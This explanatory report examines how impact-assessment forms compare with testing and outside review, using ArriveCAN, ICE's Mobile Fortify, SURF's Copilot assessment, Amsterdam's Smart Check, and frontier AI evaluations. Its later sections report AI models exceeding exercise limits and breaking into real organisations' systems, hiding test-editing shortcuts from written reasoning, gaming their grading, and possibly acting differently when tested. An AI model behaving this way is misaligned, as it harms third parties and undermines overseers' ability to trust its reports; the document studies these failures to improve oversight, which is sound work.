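ArriveCAN had a published AIA, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021), which the Open Government Portal dates to 27 October 2021. According to its official description, it is about "ArriveCAN Proof of Vaccination Recognition", the part of the app that scanned a traveller's proof of vaccination and converted the image into machine-readable text.

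The fault was in separate code that combined the scan result with other details to decide whether the traveller was exempt. Judging by the title and description, that code was outside the assessment's scope. It was also ordinary software rather than AI. A form that covers only the AI component can miss a fault in the code that turns the AI's output into an instruction to someone.

The health agency's answers went further than the title, though. In a passage that the Privacy Commissioner quotes, the agency wrote that the impacts of "ArriveCAN outputs" in general were not necessarily significant and could be reversed. Its example was a proof of vaccination that the app could not recognise. An officer would then inspect the document and decide, so the impact would be "both reversible and brief in duration". This reasoning contributed to the rating of level 2 out of 4.

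The example covers a scan that visibly fails and goes to an officer, but not the app reaching a wrong conclusion and acting on it after the officer has finished. The impact was also not necessarily brief, because quarantine lasted 14 days. Someone who received the notice on 28 June and obeyed it could have finished on 12 July, two days before the border agency identified the defect.

Anyone who relied on the assessment in July 2022 would have been falsely reassured. The defect did not exist when the health agency wrote its answers, about eight months before version 3.0. However, its answer about human review may already have been too optimistic in 2021, given the link between the officers' program and the app.

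The assessment was also old compared with the software, for which the border agency developed 177 further releases in two and a half years, about one every five days. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that they knew of only one assessment, done a year and a half after ArriveCAN's launch. The witness said federal policy called for a new assessment whenever the government significantly updated the app, and blamed the fault on a June update that added an advance border declaration to the Apple version.

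A new assessment in June of that year would probably have missed the fault too. The border agency could have truthfully reported thousands of tests and a human review of doubtful cases. To find the fault, someone had to save a half-finished form on an iPhone, reopen it and look at one field.

A more specific question might have led someone to do that. The Privacy Commissioner expected the border agency to identify the errors that would hurt people most and test rigorously for them. A form could require such a list, with a test result for each error. The agency could easily have listed this error, because since at least 27 April its contact page had offered a form for vaccinated people who were wrongly receiving quarantine notices.

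### How travellers' complaints revealed the fault

The border agency told the Privacy Commissioner that it had found the defect on 14 July, 16 days after the release, through that contact page and its phone lines. It fixed the app by 20 July, and the health agency emailed the affected travellers on 26 July.

The complaints could probably have led to the defect sooner. Since May, phone staff had told vaccinated callers who received quarantine notices to ignore them and explain the situation when a health officer rang. This was good advice for each caller, but it may have let staff close the calls without anyone asking why there were so many. Monitoring the overall statistics would have been less useful. The agency argued, and the Commissioner accepted, that a fault in 0.5% of submissions would not have stood out while travel patterns were changing.

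The Commissioner concluded that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act, which requires federal institutions to take all reasonable steps to make sure the personal information they use in decisions is accurate. The agency had not tested rigorously enough for the most harmful errors, and its human review did not control what the app sent out. It had also been too slow to act on complaints.

The agency disagreed, arguing that nobody can find every error before a release and that constantly changing emergency rules had forced it to compromise on its usual practice. The Commissioner agreed that perfection was impossible. But the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form was unusual or unforeseeable. The app was also more than two years old by then, and no urgent rule change seemed to explain the error.

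The agency at first refused to correct the travellers' records. It later told the Commissioner that it had corrected them on 30 May 2023, the day the findings went to Parliament. It had already added 100 regression tests for the form's save feature, so the missing tests were not hard to write once someone knew what to look for.

### Mobile Fortify's unfinished safeguards

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces, fingerprints and identity documents. The app sends the images to government matching systems and displays possible matches with personal details. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) put it into use on 20 May 2025.

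Eight months later, in January 2026, ICE's public inventory entry for the app still listed nearly every safeguard as unfinished. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Mobile Fortify* lists the impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". It also lists pre-deployment testing as "in progress", although ICE had deployed the app long before. The department had not yet described any potential impacts because it planned to identify them during the assessment.

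The entry's answer about operator training repeats its answer about monitoring, which is that monitoring protocols are being developed. Either someone copied the text without reading the question, or the data got mixed up before it reached the website. Anyone who read the page could spot the error without access to the app.

ICE presumably knew that its assessment was unfinished, so its filing disclosed the gap rather than detected it. The disclosure was still useful because journalists and civil liberties groups could see which safeguards were missing and ask about them before the deadline. The gap was visible partly because the form let ICE answer "in progress". On a form that accepts planned work, such as the Australian pilot form, ICE might have given a satisfactory answer on the same facts.

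The entry contains much less about whether the app identifies people correctly. ICE wrote that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and referred readers to CBP's entry, so CBP may have tested them. But according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, the app searches systems built for border screening and similar work, and ICE uses it on people its agents meet in the street. Poor light or an awkward angle could make matches less reliable there.

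The app has made at least one mistake. An online encyclopedia article, *Mobile Fortify*, cites a January 2026 report by the news site 404 Media about a woman whom agents scanned twice. The scans produced two different names, so at least one was wrong, and her lawyers said both were. One case is not enough to estimate the error rate, but it shows why the missing appeal process mattered.

A short privacy threshold analysis of ICE's Mobile Fortify app also produced a warning that had little effect. Biometric Update quotes the privacy officers' finding that the app "is privacy sensitive and requires a Privacy Impact Assessment". ICE did not publish one for the app and relied instead on its 2019 assessment of an enforcement database. *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, criticised the lack of a dedicated assessment.

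Reusing an assessment can be reasonable if the new tool does much the same thing as the old one. Biometric Update argues that Mobile Fortify does not, because the 2019 document dealt with biometric data only for people ICE already knew. Agents can use Mobile Fortify on strangers, including US citizens, who cannot decline. CBP keeps the images for 15 years even if there is no match. The short form had correctly shown that a full assessment was needed, but nothing forced ICE to carry out a new one.

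### After the April deadline

The department had not published an update when FedScoop checked after the 3 April deadline for finishing the safeguards or stopping the app. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), it posted one in July, with most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses filled in.

Mobile Fortify was still in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) dates the app's new entry to 12 June. The answer about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights had changed to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The entry gave no monitoring results or accuracy figure for the app.

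ICE may have done serious work between January and the summer, but outsiders learned more from the January answer, which showed that a particular safeguard was missing. The summer answer showed only that the department considered its own protocols sufficient, and outsiders could not tell from it whether those protocols had caught any misidentifications.

Even the full impact assessment may omit important differences in performance between demographic groups. EconoTimes notes that the current White House guidance does not repeat an explicit 2024 requirement to assess these differences. An agency could therefore complete the assessment for a face recognition tool without reporting whether the tool makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

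The same update made some other entries less informative. ICE changed the status of a licence plate tool from deployed to pilot and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had been "in progress". CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact and deleted the safeguard answers it had already given. FedScoop found no justification for either change, and the July version does not show that the deleted answers ever existed.

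Reviewers also disagreed about the inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February that the January version contained the required information, as EconoTimes reports. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued in October that the department and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. The auditors had checked whether the information was present, a test that an entry of "in progress" passes. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could use the information to judge a system's risks.

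An entry can expose a gap only if the department publishes it. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses on an internal list that the department had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification. Future gaps may also be harder to see. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in force since September allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but a critic quoted in the article says it needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date.

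The unfinished safeguards do not seem to have made ICE more cautious about the technology. In June, two months after the deadline, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

### The Dutch assessment of Copilot

SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes. Its members wanted to know whether they could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions and drafts text using a person's emails, files and meetings. SURF commissioned a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from the consultancy Privacy Company and published it in December 2024. The consultants found four high risks and seven low ones, and SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being.

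Besides using Microsoft's documentation, Privacy Company's consultants used Copilot with test accounts and recorded the data it sent. They also asked Microsoft for the personal data it held about the test users, as EU law entitles people to do, and compared the reply with their own records. Researchers check app privacy labels in a similar way, but the consultants did this as part of the assessment.

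Several of the high risks concerned data about how people use Copilot. Microsoft's explanations and its replies to the requests did not make clear enough what it collected or how long it kept the data. Another high risk was that Copilot could give wrong or incomplete information about a person, which a colleague might believe. A university that answered a questionnaire using Microsoft's documents could have overlooked both problems, because the documents were unclear about the usage data and the errors about people only appear when someone uses the product.

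Microsoft presumably knew what data it was collecting, but the universities did not. Because they had to decide whether to use the product, the assessment counts as detection for them.

The findings also led Microsoft to take measures after discussions with SURF. SURF's revised assessment, published in September 2025, no longer listed any high risks. Two medium risks remained, about inaccurate personal information and how long Microsoft kept some usage data, and SURF now advised caution instead of advising against Copilot.

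A single college would have struggled to do this. It could hardly afford such tests for every product, and Microsoft would have had less reason to respond to one customer than to a whole country's universities.

The legal requirement still helped, because it gave SURF's members a strong reason to want a DPIA. But it does not oblige anyone to record network traffic, and many organisations complete DPIAs without doing so.

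### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam wanted a model that would select welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud, and that would treat applicants fairly. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project, called Smart Check, in a joint 2025 investigation. The developers did not let the model use applicants' nationality, gender or age, but they still tested it for bias because other details can be related to these characteristics.

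The first tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others, and the gap shrank. At this point the city could have truthfully stated on any form that it had tested for bias, found some and corrected it.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The results were biased again, but now against Dutch citizens and women, whom the model wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

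Measurement revealed the fault both times, and the second measurement mattered more because it used new applications. The training data came from past investigations, so the people in it may have differed from those who applied in 2023. Part of the new gap may also have been due to chance if the groups in the pilot were small. Either way, the city could not have relied on the good result from the old data.

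The Australian pilot form includes a question about whether there is a way to measure fairness. Amsterdam could have answered "yes" when the model was biased against foreigners, when it seemed fair, and when it was biased against women.

The city's Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, opposed the project because it did not want the city to use an algorithm to treat applicants as potential suspects. The council's advice did not reveal the bias in the pilot, but it identified a possible harm that equal error rates across groups would not have removed.

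Testing succeeded in the case of Smart Check, but it was expensive. The city spent years on a model that it never put into regular use, and the pilot subjected some applicants to the model while it was unfair. A city that only filled in a form would have saved money at first, but it might still be using the model.

### Faults that never become public

These four cases are not a fair sample. The ArriveCAN fault became public because thousands of people received an alarming message that they knew was wrong. If the app had instead told 10,200 unvaccinated travellers that they were exempt, few of them would have complained. People rejected by a hiring model may not know that a model was involved.

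Public reports also make forms look worse at finding faults than they are, because teams have no reason to report faults they fix before launch. For example, a team answering a question about its data might notice that one region is missing and add it. On the published Canadian form, this would probably appear as another "yes" about checking the data, so a reader could not tell that team from one that did no new checking.

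Suppose that forms help 100 teams find a serious fault, while another 20 teams complete the form and miss one. If 2 of the successes and 10 of the failures become public, the form will have failed in 10 of the 12 public cases, even though it helped in 100 of all 120. Public cases could also make forms look more effective than they are, if forms missed hundreds of faults that nobody noticed.

The two successes are unusual in other ways. SURF negotiates for many institutions at once, and Amsterdam had the money for a long experiment and let journalists examine it. Both organisations might have found the problems without a form. The cases also can't show how often outside experts or bias tests miss something, because tests that find nothing rarely make the news.

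Even so, ArriveCAN and Smart Check show that a true "yes" can accompany a serious fault. To estimate how common this is, researchers would need records of the faults that teams fixed quietly. Software teams often keep such records, logging each defect with the date and the person or test that found it. The border agency's logs for its 177 releases could show how many defects its tests caught before travellers did, and whether the AIA led anyone to find a defect.

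## Model tests and outside reviews compared with developers' own statements

Amsterdam discovered that its welfare model was unfair by running it on new applications and counting those it wrongly flagged. Developers of the most advanced AI models collect far more such evidence, and some let outsiders review it. Their experience helps show what a yes/no question about a model's behaviour must include for a "yes" to be informative.

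### Reliability over repeated trials

A team might expect to answer "Is the system reliable?" with yes or no. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with four slightly different versions of the same task.

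The researchers, who work at Google, asked every model each question six times. From the answers, they calculated how often a model is right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if asked each of the four versions four times. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
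| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try. Small differences between models also grew over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind over 16 tries.

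If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 attempts at a question right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it mostly failed the same few questions repeatedly. Most users would therefore see few errors, but anyone whose case resembles one of those questions could keep getting wrong answers. For example, a benefits model with this pattern could be right for 98% of claimants and wrong every month for the other 2%.

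The percentages do not apply to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and they tested the models without tools such as a calculator. The study also does not show that people are more reliable. A single person was right 91% of the time on the original version of each question, but nobody had to answer the same question 16 times.

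The score also depends on the model's settings. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to do less reasoning before answering, its 16-try score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but hardly changed on tasks about pictures. If a department switched to the cheaper setting after approval, its system could become much less reliable while its "yes" about reliability stayed in place.

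An attestation question needs to specify a task, a threshold and a number of trials. Suppose a department uses a model to sort incoming letters and can tolerate 1% going to the wrong team. If staff test ten letters and all arrive correctly, they have learned little, because a model that misdirects 10% of letters would pass that test about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, they would need to test 299 randomly chosen letters without finding a mistake.

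A yes/no answer can provide this evidence if the question specifies the task, the number of trials and the threshold. For example, the truthful answer for a faulty system would rarely be "yes" if the question were "Did the system correctly sort all 299 letters drawn at random from last month's post?" Most items on the Australian and Canadian forms leave out the threshold and the number of trials, and often the task too.

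*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for testing AI in the UK public sector, comes closer because its example results are claims about behaviour that someone else could check. It advises teams to write down target values at the start of a project and then record results, such as 92% accuracy against a target of 90%, or a false negative rate of 5% for one group and 9% for another. The number of cases also matters. If the 92% came from 100 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, so the team could not yet tell whether it had met its target.

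Repeated trials matter even more when dangerous behaviour occurs only some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

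At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off, so the rate in normal use could be very different.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A form could also fail by recording a number that improves while the system's behaviour does not. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct, including shortcuts that get a model credit for a task without doing it properly. For example, a model that has to repair a program might instead edit the test that the program keeps failing, and write in its reasoning that this is easier.

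*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training rewards both equally, because the penalty depends only on what the model writes. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty is introduced and 100 after, but mentions 80 of them before and 30 after. Someone who counted the mentions would report a large improvement, although the number of shortcuts hadn't changed.

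The developer is left with a misleading figure and also loses a way to notice later problems. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To count a model's undisclosed shortcuts, someone has to examine what it did, for instance by checking whether it changed the test file.

A team in this position could truthfully answer "yes" if a form asked whether it monitors its model for shortcuts and whether the number had fallen. The answer would include a measurement, which most forms don't require, but the team would have measured the wrong thing. The child abuse screening tool in Allegheny County had a similar weakness, because its developers could measure repeat reports more easily than abuse.

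Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted, and it did not. In rare cases during training, though, the model tried to game its own grading. A yes/no answer to "Does the model try to cheat?" would leave out either how rarely this happened or that it happened at all.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claims

When no single test can settle a question, a company has to argue from many pieces of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for catastrophic harm from Claude models. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low as of July. It divided the argument into numbered claims, such as that strong covert capabilities are unlikely and that severe, widespread, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

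Anthropic's previous report had rated the risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A yes/no question about whether the risk was acceptable would probably have had the same answer both times.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' still-limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

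"Yes, the risk is low" can mean either that a model cannot do much damage or that its safeguards work. The difference matters because a conclusion based on limited capability may stop being true when the company releases a more capable model, while one based on working safeguards is more likely to last.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. The "low" rating may therefore share the weakness of a "yes" that nearly all faulty systems also get.

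Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. The reviewers read the internal version, and the withheld examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was accurate.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's argument and not its models. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

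METR has also rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, which makes its agreement in other cases more informative. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### What reviewers may see and publish

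METR had much more access to internal data for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to trust them without seeing most of that evidence.

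A company's statement that a figure is below a threshold can hide how close it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

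"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the private estimate, but it would have been equally true of a factor of 1.2. A team answering a yes/no question with a threshold can leave the same impression, which is a reason for the team to report the figure and its uncertainty with the answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

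Some outside reviews rely heavily on developers' own statements. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one of its staff. METR also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. METR was not paid, so it lacked the financial incentive of the auditors in Gujarat. But it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

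Outsiders also struggle to find out whether a company has kept its safety promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing these promises is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. For example, it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to "test for serious risks before release" if nobody has defined a serious risk or an adequate test.

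A company may also not know that one of its own safeguards has lapsed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and afterwards it raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. During those months, staff could have answered "yes" in good faith when asked whether the company had such filters. A question about when someone last confirmed that the filters were working, and on how much of the traffic, would have been more likely to expose the gap.

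### What tests and searches miss

Tests cover only the conditions their designers thought of, and a tiny change to a question can affect the result. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong or missing, compared with 11 across the other three versions combined. A team that had tested only those three would have concluded that most of the models could do the task.

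A test can also fail to find the upper limit of a model's abilities because it is too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find this limit, but the model did so well that METR would have needed more hard tasks to set one. The result gives a rough lower bound on the model's abilities, but a safety argument based on limited capabilities needs an upper limit.

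Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own report and accepts that such awareness may be more common than it believes. A model might notice that a task is oddly artificial, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not anticipate a surprise inspection. Cotra raises a related problem with the alignment scores that companies publish, since training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

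The people running a test are sometimes wrong about how it is set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the open internet. If a form had included the item "Tests take place in an isolated environment", the staff would presumably have ticked "yes".

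Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which the company noticed only in August, when having to give METR its records led it to look at them again. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. This counts as detection in the strict sense because nobody at the company had known about the incident, and the company found it before METR had read any of the files.

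Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This result is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing models from its own family and could have overlooked the same things they did.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

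Few organisations that buy or build an ordinary AI system will get a review from METR. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process, modelled partly on business accounting, that outside professionals could use on any system. The reviewer interviews people in up to six roles, from the leaders who ordered the system to the people it affects, and collects the data, code and test results.

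The reviewer then grades each stage of the project on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and the outcome. A team with excellent procedures and a poor model would get a high process grade and a low outcome grade, whereas a typical form would record only the procedures. The overall grade also has four levels, and the lowest means the reviewer did not have enough access to judge. Most yes/no forms have no such penalty for a team that withholds its test results.

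Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, and the other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and then asked six experts for their opinion of the process.

The interviews revealed problems that a form would probably have missed. The company had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool would work. Nobody had properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use it, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed it. On the housing project, a staff member who wanted to know how the model affected people had no way to find out.

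These findings are useful, but the people interviewed already knew about the problems. The process combined what different employees knew, and for the tagging tool it did so after the company had abandoned the project. The researchers also collected no data on the systems' outcomes, such as how well the models performed. The pilots therefore tested how well the process uncovers bad management, but not whether it can find faults in a model.

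Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They think a proper test would apply the process to randomly chosen projects and follow them for years. A research centre sponsored by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers partly funded their work, and accounting firms could earn money from a market in AI assurance.

The market for these reviews may not appear by itself. One of the six experts, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to one, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Others mentioned the time and money required. The audits in Gujarat took place because a court required them, and an AI version might need a similar mandate.

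### What a form can add to a test

Staff turnover was also a problem in both pilots. Those who remained struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model. A simple, dated page naming the person responsible and stating the system's purpose and the reasons for building it could have reduced the problem.

A named owner gives testers someone to ask and people with complaints someone to contact. For weeks, ArriveCAN's phone staff told callers to ignore the false quarantine notices, and they might have reported the pattern sooner if one person had been responsible for wrong notices. If the named person lacks the authority to fix or stop the system, however, the form only records whom to blame.

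A stated purpose helps a tester decide what to test. Claude Fable 5.1's 16-try score was 46 percentage points lower on questions with pictures than on questions with text alone. If a department states on its form that the system will read scanned letters, a tester knows to use scans. A stated purpose also makes it possible to notice when staff start using the system for something else, such as deciding which letters deserve a reply. If a team writes down its target error rate before the test, it cannot later choose a target that its results happen to meet.

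Testing alone also can't reveal some facts about a model. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI answer what METR called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that its measurements of the model's capabilities and the results of monitoring the model were not misleading. The checklist supported an evaluation already under way, and METR knew which doubts it needed the answers to settle.

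One such doubt could be whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A tester who reads that reasoning for signs of cheating needs to know this, and usually only the developer can tell them. But Google applied its penalty by accident, so a developer in the same position could answer "no" in good faith until someone inspected the training run.
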